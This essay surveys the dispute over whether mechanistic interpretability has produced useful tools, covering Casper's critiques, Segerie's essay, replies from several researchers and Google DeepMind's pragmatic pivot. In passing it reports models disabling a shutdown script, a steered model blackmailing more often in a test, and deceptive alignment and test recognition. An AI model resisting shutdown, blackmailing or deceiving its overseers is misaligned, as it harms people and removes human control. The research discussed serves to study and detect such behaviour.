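# How interpretability researchers answered the charge that their work produced few useful tools

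## Circuit research and the four charges against it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers train a network rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are right, so engineers can measure what the finished network does without knowing how it does it. The field grew out of studies of image classifiers in the late 2010s, many of them in the online journal *Distill*, and later moved to language models. Many of its practitioners hope it will expose faults, including dangerous ones, that ordinary testing misses.

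Since 2022, critics, including some who work in the field, have argued that the research has given engineers almost nothing they can use. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that success stories were increasing quickly, but that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

### Features, circuits and the tools that look for them

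Suppose a company runs a chat model that must recognise harmful requests and refuse them. A user types "How do I build a bomb?" The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. The model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, so if it treats the bomb question differently from a question about baking bread, the difference must show up somewhere in the activations, which change with the input.

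A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate this. Suppose the bread question produces (3, 0.5) and the bomb question produces (3, 4). The first number might track whether the input is a how-to question and the second whether the request is harmful, in which case the harmfulness feature is the direction (0, 1). In real networks, features rarely match single numbers this neatly. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things.

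A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the word "bomb" might excite a weapons feature, which excites a harmful-request feature, which makes a refusal more likely. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) set out the programme in three claims, all of which they labelled speculative: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect them, and similar features and circuits recur across different models.

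Five years later, researchers at Anthropic traced something very like the bomb circuit in a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes their method, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable component trained to imitate them, then graphs which features influence which on a given prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt spelled out the letters B, O, M, B and demanded immediate instructions. In the graph for the refusal, features for bombs and weapons activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote "I", the first word of the reply. The graph describes the imitation, so it holds for the original model only as far as the imitation is faithful.

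Three tools come up repeatedly in the dispute over usefulness. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property, is the oldest and takes the fewest resources. To detect harmful requests, for example, an engineer collects requests, labels each as harmful or harmless, records the activations *h*, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is positive for the harmful ones. With *w* = (0, 1) and *b* = −2, the bread question scores −1.5 and the bomb question scores 2. The engineer has to know in advance what to look for, and high accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

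A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength with which that direction appears in the input. The dictionary has more directions than *h* has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Training usually enforces this by penalising both the reconstruction error and the total size of the strengths. According to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025), researchers proposed SAEs as a remedy for superposition. Each dictionary item is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent matches one feature. To label a latent, a researcher reads the inputs that activate it most strongly and guesses what it stands for. If each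 latent does match one feature, the harmfulness feature will appear in the dictionary without anyone having specified it in advance.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Adding (0, 4) to the bread question's activations gives (3, 4.5). If the model relies on that direction, it will now refuse to explain bread. Steering therefore provides evidence about causes, which a probe alone cannot. Refusal in real models turned out to be a favourable case, since researchers found a single direction that seemed to control it. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steers along four distinct refusal directions and produces refusals in different styles, so the single-direction account is probably too simple.

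### Who does this work, and why

The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) represents the field fairly well. It includes researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from the non-profit and independent groups Apollo Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI and Decode Research, and from universities such as MIT and Harvard. OpenAI has also had an interpretability team. The paper describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals.

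Groups that work on AI safety usually have more specific aims. Some want to verify that a model would never do certain things. Others want to catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation but pursues something else when it can get away with it. Behavioural tests are weak against deceptive alignment almost by definition, since the model passes them, and this is the main reason safety researchers thought it worth looking inside models at all. Because the field offered its work as protection for the public, critics expected more from it than insight.

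### The survey and the four charges

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks and called the "status quo in interpretability research" "largely unproductive". They said too many papers showed a method's best case, and wanted researchers to judge methods by their average or worst case, on neurons and tasks drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. They also wanted methods that need little human attention. Above all they wanted benchmarks, and pointed to ImageNet, the shared image-classification test that had driven a decade of progress in computer vision. They suggested that an interpretability benchmark could measure which tools find a known flaw planted in a network.

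The survey also says that many tools have proved useful for practical insight and debugging. But when a reader of its announcement, *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability*, asked for the field's greatest achievements so far, the reply pointed to one paragraph on the tenth page. That paragraph cites papers that had used interpretability tools to build new adversarial inputs (inputs made to fool a network), to guide a manual change with a predictable effect, or to reverse-engineer a network.

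Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who co-wrote the survey, made the case more specific in a twelve-post series that began on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. The sixth post names circuit research and makes four charges against it.

Casper's first charge was cherry-picking. A 2017 article by Olah and colleagues had presented feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images on its cover are easy to describe. Casper compared them with a few random images from OpenAI Microscope, a public library of feature visualisations, and most of those are murky. He worked with such images often and called the murky ones typical. Olah and colleagues also described a neuron that seemed to respond to cats, foxes and car hoods, and supported this reading with the real photographs that excited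 it most. The photographs might have been enough on their own. When Borowski and colleagues compared the two methods in 2020, people predicted a neuron's response better from photographs than from generated images.

The problem is worse for circuits because a network of any size contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. A researcher who looks through many of them and publishes the ones that seem to make sense will have something to publish even if the interpretation is wrong. Statisticians correct for this when they test many hypotheses at once, and Casper noted that *Zoom In* made no such correction. He accepted the essay's curve-detecting circuits as hypotheses but objected to treating them as findings. He thought this habit would pull the whole field toward methods that work well in the best case but fail in the ordinary one.

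His second charge concerned toy models and toy tasks. In the celebrated results of the period, researchers explained how an image network detects curves, how a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) adds numbers in modular arithmetic, and how "induction heads" in language models find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Wang and colleagues did study a real language model, GPT-2 small, but on a narrow task. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shops, and John gave some milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found a circuit that, on their account, collects the names, drops any that appear twice and outputs the one left over.

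Casper wrote a counterexample to the rule. In it, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair of roller skates to someone the model must name. The rule picks Alice, the only name that doesn't appear twice. GPT-2 small correctly answers Charlie, so it must be doing something that the published circuit leaves out.

The post also makes a more general argument, arguably its best. A person can guess the algorithm for each of these tasks before opening the network. But deep learning is needed only for problems that nobody knows how to program, and the failures that matter in high-stakes systems will presumably come from mechanisms that nobody would have guessed. Success on guessable tasks is therefore poor evidence of success on the others. Casper added that the papers did not explain how the tasks were chosen, so some researchers may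 have tried several and reported the one that worked.

The third charge, dependence on human labour, follows from the second. The hard step is finding a good hypothesis about the mechanism, and in these studies experts did this by hand, with great effort, for tiny systems. Casper compared the step to program synthesis and to translation between programming languages, both notoriously hard, and concluded that automating it was the only kind of mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. A commenter under the post thought full automation was unnecessary if the human labour grew very slowly with the size of the network, for instance logarithmically. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the charge, since nobody had shown growth that slow either.

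The last charge was that circuit research had failed to produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Casper asked readers how impressed they would be by news that mechanistic researchers had found and removed the neurons behind a model's biases, labelled the kinds of input on which it tends to fail, cut its error rate in a high-stakes setting, and recovered trojans (hidden triggers for bad behaviour that someone has planted in a network). Other researchers had already done all of these things without studying circuits.

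He was also suspicious of the claim to have found "the" subnetwork for a task. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can "train" a network just by deleting the weights that do not help. If deletion alone can make a network perform a task, a subnetwork that performs the task in isolation may not be what the full network uses.

### Three tests of a useful tool

A demand for usefulness is empty until someone says what would count. Casper's third post rejects two common answers. One is intuition: the researcher looks at the output, finds it sensible and writes it up. The other is a measurement that has little to do with any practical purpose, such as the score that the method itself optimised during training. (He confessed to having relied on proxy measures in earlier work of his own.)

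Casper's example is a neuron that seems to respond to dogs. The picture that excites it looks like a dog, which suggests a hypothesis. The neuron also fires more on photographs of dogs than on other photographs. This is better evidence but not enough, because a neuron that correlates with dogs may be doing something more complicated. The researcher then deletes the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs but otherwise works as before. This holds even for dog pictures that are out of distribution (OOD), meaning they differ in kind from the training data. Casper would give the interpretation some credit after this test.

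He generalised this into three tests. A tool is useful if it helps people or automated processes to do at least one of the following, and to do it competitively:

1. predict how a system will behave on new inputs, especially OOD ones;
2. control the system, by guiding edits to it;
3. replace the system, or a part that does a nontrivial job, with something simpler that does the same job.

For the chat model, a researcher might meet the first test by learning from the activations that requests in some obscure dialect don't activate the harmfulness feature, and then confirming that the model answers them. An engineer might meet the second by editing the model so that it stops refusing innocent chemistry questions, without changing anything else. A short program that flags the same requests as the network does would meet the third. All three are, or lead to, downstream tasks, which are tasks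 that one can state without mentioning interpretability.

"Competitively" is the most important word. It requires a baseline, the simpler or less resource-intensive method that a new tool must beat on the same task. *EIS II*, the second post of the sequence, illustrates this with a parable based on a real scandal of 2015, when Google's image classifier labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a brilliant circuits researcher works extremely hard on the model, finds the neurons and weights that seem to be involved, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account. Casper concludes that nobody should favour a difficult or interesting method over an easy one that fixes the fault, or judge different kinds of tool by different standards. If rewriting the prompt or retraining on better data works as well, the circuit analysis, however deep, has not helped the engineer.

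To avoid picking examples himself, Casper reviewed every paper at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, with "interpretability" in its title. He found four, a very small sample, and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. None studied circuits; they concerned influential training examples, a logic for describing models, redundant image patches and maps of important pixels. The result is therefore evidence against interpretability as practised across machine learning, but not much evidence about the mechanistic branch. For that branch Casper relied on papers he had chosen himself, though they were the prominent ones and most people would have chosen a similar list. He also reported his own early benchmark, in which people used nine methods to identify twelve planted trojans in an image classifier. Even the better methods succeeded less than half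 the time on average.

### What Casper granted

Casper wrote as a colleague, and had discussed the post with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Nanda had corrected a misreading in a draft. Casper called the circuits research valuable and foundational to his own thinking. He praised Wang and colleagues for careful ablation tests, in which researchers delete a component to see what breaks. He thought the studies of curve detection and modular addition were thorough enough to leave little doubt about how those networks worked. He said every paper he discussed made a fairly compelling case for its hypothesis.

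This praise is slightly at odds with the charges. The two studies he found most thorough are both on his list of toy tasks. This is probably not a coincidence, because the tasks' small size made thorough study possible. A researcher in 2022 who tried to answer both charges would have had to give up some rigour to gain some realism, or the reverse.

Casper did not want exploratory work to stop either, and wrote that engineers explore all the time. He objected that exploration took up most of the field's effort, and he wanted researchers to say when they were exploring and be able to explain how the work could lead to something practical. In a May 2023 podcast interview, he gave Daniel Filan three reasons for leaning toward engineering: powerful systems might arrive soon, the field was unbalanced and needed to move toward the middle, and practical tasks show whether a field is making progress,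 which can stay unclear for years in exploratory work. He also thought the shortage of tools was "kind of okay" and to be expected in a young field that had not yet settled what it was looking for.

### The wider claim that interpretability cannot reduce AI risk

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught interpretability and steered students toward it, published a much broader attack. Nanda had earlier listed twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risk from advanced AI, and Segerie disputed most of them. He argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". One example, close to the running one, was the filter that the image generator Stable Diffusion used against forbidden content. It measured how similar each generated image was to a list of taboo concepts. The filter was crude, but interpretability had not produced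 a more convenient one.

Segerie's other arguments in the essay concern strategy. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie thought this was hopeless because single features aren't dangerous by themselves. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns, and the chat model above needs some representation of harm to refuse harmful requests. He also worried that insight into networks would help people build more powerful ones, and that too much talent was going into interpretability. In one training programme for newcomers to AI safety, fourteen of sixteen final projects were on the subject. He argued that even a complete solution to interpretability would leave the world in danger unless those who build AI coordinated with each other. He still wanted some people to work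 on it.

Segerie later reviewed the essay claim by claim and stated how confident he now was in each. He thought the fear that useful results would be too dangerous to publish was basically wrong, and the broader fear that the research would speed up AI capabilities was probably wrong. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked better than he expected, so listing features now seemed to him perhaps not hopeless, although he noted that an SAE that reconstructs only 65% of the variance in the activations corresponds to a much poorer model. He also considered his verdict that using interpretability to audit models for deception was "out of reach" to have become a little too strong.

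He conceded less on usefulness. He could not name one mechanistic technique that beat classical methods at a practical goal outside toy models, but he marked the general claim as uncertain, between 30% and 70%. He also mentioned one company's report that steering with SAEs had outperformed prompting on very long inputs, though he cautioned that this might still be a toy example.

The retraction shows why two claims in this debate should be kept separate. The usefulness charge is about whether existing methods based on a model's internals beat the baseline on a given task. Experiments can answer that, and the answer can change from year to year. The wider claim is about whether interpretability reduces AI risk, and whether it does so better than other uses of the same people and money. That depends on forecasts, politics and what the alternatives would achieve. Interpretability could pass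 all three of Casper's tests and still matter little if the real danger is a race between companies. Work that fails them today could also matter a great deal later, as basic science sometimes does. A researcher who produces one useful tool has therefore partly answered Casper but barely addressed Segerie's larger argument.

The three critiques were also not independent, since Casper co-wrote the survey and Segerie says he began by rereading Casper's sequence. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the examples and the replies from researchers in the field matter more. Replies came quickly, some of them in the comments under Segerie's essay. In 2024 Casper opened his own view to testing by making written predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders.

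Here, a charge is "conceded" if a researcher in the field accepted it in writing, whether or not practice then changed. It is "contested" if a researcher in the field disputed the facts, their relevance or the standard applied. The same person can concede and contest one charge, for instance by agreeing that modular addition is a toy task but denying that this makes it a poor place to start.

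## Three replies: reject the test, accept it, or dispute how it is applied

Casper's charge rests on the assumption that a tool should beat the alternatives on some practical task fairly soon. Some researchers reject this test because they think nobody can foresee what basic research will be useful for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepted it in December 2025 and concluded that its work had suffered without it. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also accepts it, but mainly as a check at the end of a project, after researchers have found something by following their curiosity.

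### Research whose uses nobody can foresee

Richard Ngo rejected the test in a comment under Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He thought Segerie was applying the wrong type of reasoning to novel science, and compared it to trying to describe the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify the practical use of astronomy. Ngo called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thought this was reason enough to do it. He thought safety researchers too often start from a desired end and reason backward to what they should do today, and he wanted them to spend more time on whatever lines of investigation give useful feedback now. He conceded that, based on Segerie's figures for junior researchers, people were probably putting too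 much weight on interpretability.

Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much", and that one can judge a research direction only by its particular merits and difficulties. He seems right. A researcher in any obscure field could cite Galileo, but people remember Galileo because astronomy turned out to be valuable. Arguing from famous successes relies on cherry-picked examples, the same weakness Casper found in circuit papers.

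But Ngo also claimed that interpretability is the best route to a principled understanding, and this claim doesn't depend on the example of Galileo. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people who want a theory of deep learning should work on one directly and use interpretability to find out where existing theories break down. Someone in the thread replied that interpretability had already turned up phenomena as basic as superposition and induction heads.

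Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered Segerie on different grounds and spoke only for himself. He saw interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", meaning new things researchers can do with a model and use to build safety techniques. One of his examples concerns debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. If a tool could verify claims about what a model is "thinking about" as it answers, each debater could attack the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments, though Shah was not sure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. He also imagined a tool that finds the key considerations behind an output. Testers could use it to design situations that make the model fail, and investigators could use it after an early accident to learn whether the model had deceived anyone, exploited a badly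 specified goal or just not known a relevant fact.

Shah was becoming less excited about tracing the circuits for algorithmic tasks by hand, because these projects kept reusing techniques that researchers had already vetted. He wanted more work on downstream tasks, though he did not expect interpretability to beat the alternatives on them yet. He wrote that a downstream task "keeps you honest", because a researcher who doesn't understand what is going on will fail at it. He therefore accepted Casper's tasks but not, at least for the time being, the requirement that interpretability perform them "competitively". He added that some colleagues disagreed with him even on this, since the work that helps most with a task may do little about a fundamental obstacle like superposition.

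Neither Ngo nor Shah is mainly a circuit researcher. Ngo works on theories of agency. Shah heads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, as Robert Wiblin noted in a December 2025 podcast interview with him. Leo Gao, who has made the fullest case for this position, does study circuits, on OpenAI's interpretability team. He described his post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as his personal opinion. It appeared on 5 December 2025, four days after DeepMind announced its change of course.

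Gao defends the original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares this understanding to using a debugger. A programmer without one inserts print statements into a faulty program, reruns it repeatedly, learns a little each time and may form a misleading picture. With a debugger, she sees all at once how many of her assumptions were wrong. Gao expects understanding to help most where outward behaviour cannot distinguish between hypotheses, as with deceptive alignment. He also expects future systems to look very different from today's. An engineer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice that it is about to stop working than one who merely toggled settings until the problem went away.

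Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback, and he proposes two kinds of measurement. To test an explanation of a feature, a researcher describes when the feature activates, someone else predicts its activations from the description alone, and the researcher replaces the real values in the network with the predicted ones. If the description of the chat model's harmfulness feature is good, the predictions will be close to 4 for the bomb question and 0.5 for the bread question, and the model will still refuse the first and answer the second. To test an explanation of a circuit, a researcher can use causal scrubbing, which means swapping in values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance falls, the explanation has left something out.

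Gao wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. The field therefore has to use weaker metrics, and he sees progress as moving step by step to stronger ones. He thinks the main obstacle is social, because nobody wants to publish a circuit that passes a stricter test but looks no more impressive than an older one. He therefore thinks the field should value rigour more. He cites the much simpler circuits in his team's weight-sparse models as evidence of progress.

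This is a good answer to the objection that ambitious researchers cannot tell whether they are making progress. It also resembles Casper's replacement test. But Gao's metrics measure the quality of an explanation, and an engineer can reasonably ask what a better explanation is for. And although a score of zero leaves plenty of room for improvement, it is no evidence that scores will improve.

A commenter under Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent, arguing that no human can hold in mind all the detail an AI system has absorbed from the world. Even someone with unlimited time and only one question to answer about the system would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in it that would invalidate the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious.

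Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had given an idea of the scale in 2023, also under Charbel-Raphaël's essay. He thought mechanistic work probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. By this he meant that a researcher could pick parts of a model at random and nearly always explain them very well. Explanations can be shorter than the network because they use human concepts, but he guessed at most a thousand times shorter. His estimate for a model with a trillion parameters works out if each parameter counts for about one bit and each word for ten:

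$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{1000 \times 10\ \text{bits per word}} = 10^{8}\ \text{words}$$

That is about 200,000 pages, as a minimum.

Christopher Potts, of Stanford, makes a more modest case for understanding. He considers the view that "analysis is overrated", which holds that AI is engineering and that engineers follow concrete results. The moderate version is only that gathering evidence in a messy way currently takes fewer resources than stopping to look for deeper theories. Potts grants that it might be reasonable to be cautious about over-investing in any one kind of interpretability, but he thinks someone who holds this view should hope that somebody else is taking the other side. His argument supports doing some of this research but leaves open how much.

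### How Google DeepMind changed its research

On 1 December 2025 Neel Nanda announced that his team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Wiblin, who has interviewed Nanda, summarised him as warning that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead". Wiblin also calls him one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability, so the announcement carries more weight than it would from an outside critic.

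Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits to "significant tactical errors". The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents. New designs improved this score, but nobody knew what an improvement meant. Zero error would have been ideal but was unrealistic, and it was unclear how small an error was small enough for a given purpose. The team felt that it had learned little in six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned much more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would perform better out of distribution, and this was mostly false.

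The post also names obstacles that more effort has not removed. When a researcher deletes a component, the rest of the network often compensates, so the deletion no longer shows what the component did. Most existing techniques work badly on today's models, which write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns. Researchers who train larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, but the remaining error shows no sign of going away.

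The team now starts from the ultimate goal that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, should go well for the world. This goal is too remote to guide an experiment, so for each focused project the team picks a "North Star", a stepping stone that would clearly help, and then a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward the North Star. The team needs a different proxy task if success on the proposed one would not change its mind about how close the North Star is.

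Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, provide an example. Their North Star was to control what a model learns during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, even when the data contain a misleading cue. Some cues, such as hints that the model is in a training environment, can't realistically be removed. For the proxy task, they put the cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed, but deleting the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning worked. An engineer can tell whether this has succeeded without knowing what a feature is.

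Google DeepMind acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead researchers. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own proxies, and to change the task when it stops tracking the North Star.

For projects that begin with curiosity rather than a task, the post recommends a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, such as models that reason at length or real cases of misbehaviour. Toy models and GPT-2 small do not qualify, and neither do models built to misbehave, unless someone makes an unusually good case for them. This concedes much of Casper's charge about toy settings. The researchers then set a time limit. DeepMind aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive. When the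 time is up, they look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they cannot find one, they should drop the project or extend it once, again with a limit.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences. Many of these sentences began with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. They guessed that the base model already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes and the reasoning model only signals when to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label on a latent, because the hybrid could have failed.

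The last element is "method minimalism", the rule that researchers should try the simplest methods first. They start with prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and use more elaborate methods only when these fail.

In DeepMind's own example, models that were solving mathematics problems disabled a script that would have shut them down, some even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and the team ended its investigation. Confusion may not explain every case, since Palisade, a group that studies such behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally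 resisted even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind itself reports this finding and says that it could not investigate closed models.

Nobody in that study looked inside a network. The team accepts this and says that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It no longer thinks that working with internals is inherently more rigorous. Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, with case studies that had influenced his thinking.

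DeepMind's new approach is still less strict than Casper's standard in one respect. Under the approach described in the post, a project that offers a method must be compared with baselines, while one that offers understanding relevant to safety mainly needs to make a nontrivial prediction that comes true. An explanation can therefore meet DeepMind's standard even if no engineer would use it.

The team's "pivot" keeps much of the old programme. The team accepts that ambitious goals might succeed with more time and investment, and wants some of the field to keep pursuing them. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and it wants new methods, even very complex ones, if they outperform others on tasks that matter. Its members disagree about how much undirected science there should be. The team has dropped the claim that interpretability needs complete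 reverse-engineering to be useful. It would also judge ambitious work by how much it helps with tasks, a proposal it expected to be controversial.

The post thanks Casper among "the many who articulated these points before we did", together with Potts, Lindsey and others. It singles out Shah for being right about many of these points well before the rest of the team. Casper also commented on a draft. The team can therefore be counted as conceding the usefulness charge, nearly three years after Casper's series began. However, the post thanks many people, and the acknowledgement doesn't show that his posts in particular caused the change.

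### Explore first, test at the end

Jack Lindsey, a circuit researcher at Anthropic, led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced its refusal of the bomb question. According to the pivot post, he told Google DeepMind that his five-person team takes an interesting question and tries everything on it, including features, probes, steering and writing part of the model's response for it, until they understand what is going on. They can often, though not always, then apply the insight to a downstream task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final validation but not particularly helpful before that, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

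Christina Lu led one such project, which began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. Her group spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before noticing that the main axis along which the activations varied seemed to measure how much the model was being the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the activations high along this axis made the model harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it less capable. The DeepMind post accepts that starting with a search for proxy tasks might have led nowhere.

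Optimising for a task can also corrupt the result the task is supposed to measure. When Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward treating a test as real use, the model blackmailed people more often in the test scenario. This result was informative because the team had not been trying to produce blackmail. If they had searched for the steering direction that produced the most blackmail, they would have found one but learned nothing about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. They could safely optimise for a narrower target, removing the model's remarks about being in a test. But several directions removed those remarks without producing blackmail, so this target did not show which direction was the right one.

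DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team is in an unusual position. It is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, can read training transcripts that outsiders never see, and has very good taste in problems. There is something to find almost anywhere it looks. DeepMind therefore thinks the team can relax the time limits, but that most readers cannot.

That is plausible, but both sides cite only projects that worked. Lindsey's examples are explorations that led to a discovery, and DeepMind's are proxy tasks that someone solved. Neither team has published how many of its projects failed, which one would need to know to compare the two ways of working. Sam Marks, also at Anthropic, separately asks whether critics have tested interpretability on the right tasks.

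### Objections to the pivot

Ngo replied to DeepMind as he had replied to Segerie. He was sceptical of planning around theories of change, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years, because he expected such reasoning to steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, he wrote, especially before they had developed them. He also complained that a whole generation of safety researchers seemed to have "given up" on solving the fundamental problem and settled for marginal improvements.

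The pivot post had already conceded that the point about breakthroughs might be true. It argued that there is probably too much undirected science already, because researchers find it appealing, and that the next person to join the field would do more good with a practical project. It added that two weeks is a time to check in and decide whether to continue, and that a researcher who sees progress can carry on with a hard problem.

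Shah replied to the broader complaint that Ngo should acknowledge that many people believe marginal work can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress comes about in this way. Ngo then clarified his objection, saying he regretted the word "marginalist", which did not distinguish work aimed mainly at political results from work that tries to make models safer by engineering. He did not consider pragmatic interpretability a central case of the political kind, but he feared that it might drift in that direction and end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and heads of laboratories. He wanted more science, which he thought could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution works.

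This narrowed the disagreement a good deal. Ngo accepts that engineering might reduce the risk, but thinks this would take luck and that such work can easily do harm too. Shah expects engineering overall to reduce the risk substantially. No interpretability result could settle their remaining disagreement, because it is about how dangerous AI is and how much piecemeal fixes can achieve together.

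Another participant used Ngo's premise against him, arguing that open-ended curiosity had also driven the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that the field's early researchers had tried to understand cognition, but that with the rise of deep learning the field paused this effort in favour of metrics that were easier to read. He conceded that it is easy to fit such a story to the past. But if he is right, the history is also a reason to be wary of proxy tasks.

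Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made the opposite objection. He thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety for that reason. He also asked the community to reflect on what he called a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah.

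Hendrycks deserves credit for a public prediction, but the DeepMind post gives a reason to think the new approach was not fully available in 2021. The approach depends on models that do interesting things, and the team says that before 2025 nobody had seen more than minor instances of models changing their behaviour because they recognised a test. Someone could have foreseen that reverse-engineering would disappoint, but it would have been harder to say what interpretability researchers should do with the same skills instead.

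The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the new rules will select for work that does well on a metric, which may not be the work that produces understanding. Research on internals takes more resources than prompting, yet under these rules researchers compare it with methods that don't need the extra resources. In theory a team can keep two scores, one for understanding and one for the metric, but the essay predicts that "the metric one eats the other". Its example is a kind of tool that describes a network's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activation produced the description, so the tool adds little understanding, and it may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to the metric.

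DeepMind had already answered in its original post that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks she knows why a model acts deceptively can predict the smallest prompt change that will stop the deception, then try it. Another such task is a blind search for a goal that a different team has hidden in a model. These tasks partly meet the objection because they reward true explanations, but they don't favor explanations that come from inside the network. If reading the chain of thought always works better, research on internals will shrink, and DeepMind would presumably say that it should. But someone who expects to need that research later, for models whose written reasoning is no longer informative, has reason to continue it even while it gets worse results.

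One commenter asked what overall plan pragmatic interpretability is part of. Ambitious interpretability might one day yield guarantees, such as assurance that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, but the pragmatic version seemed to the commenter only to make existing strategies somewhat stronger. Nanda's team would probably not dispute this. It calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, and its own proposals are mostly ways to improve the testing, training and monitoring that companies already do.

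### Where the positions part

Much of this comes from a disagreement about what an incomplete explanation leaves out. Google DeepMind sees a network as some prominent, legible structure plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Its successes have come from the legible part, and it is willing to ignore the tail or put bounds on it. For the chat model, this is fine if the aim is to catch most requests for help making bombs. But if the aim is to show that no wording of such a request will get through, partial understanding can't rule out a dangerous exception, which may well be in the tail. Gao's programme makes most sense for someone who wants that assurance and believes it is possible.

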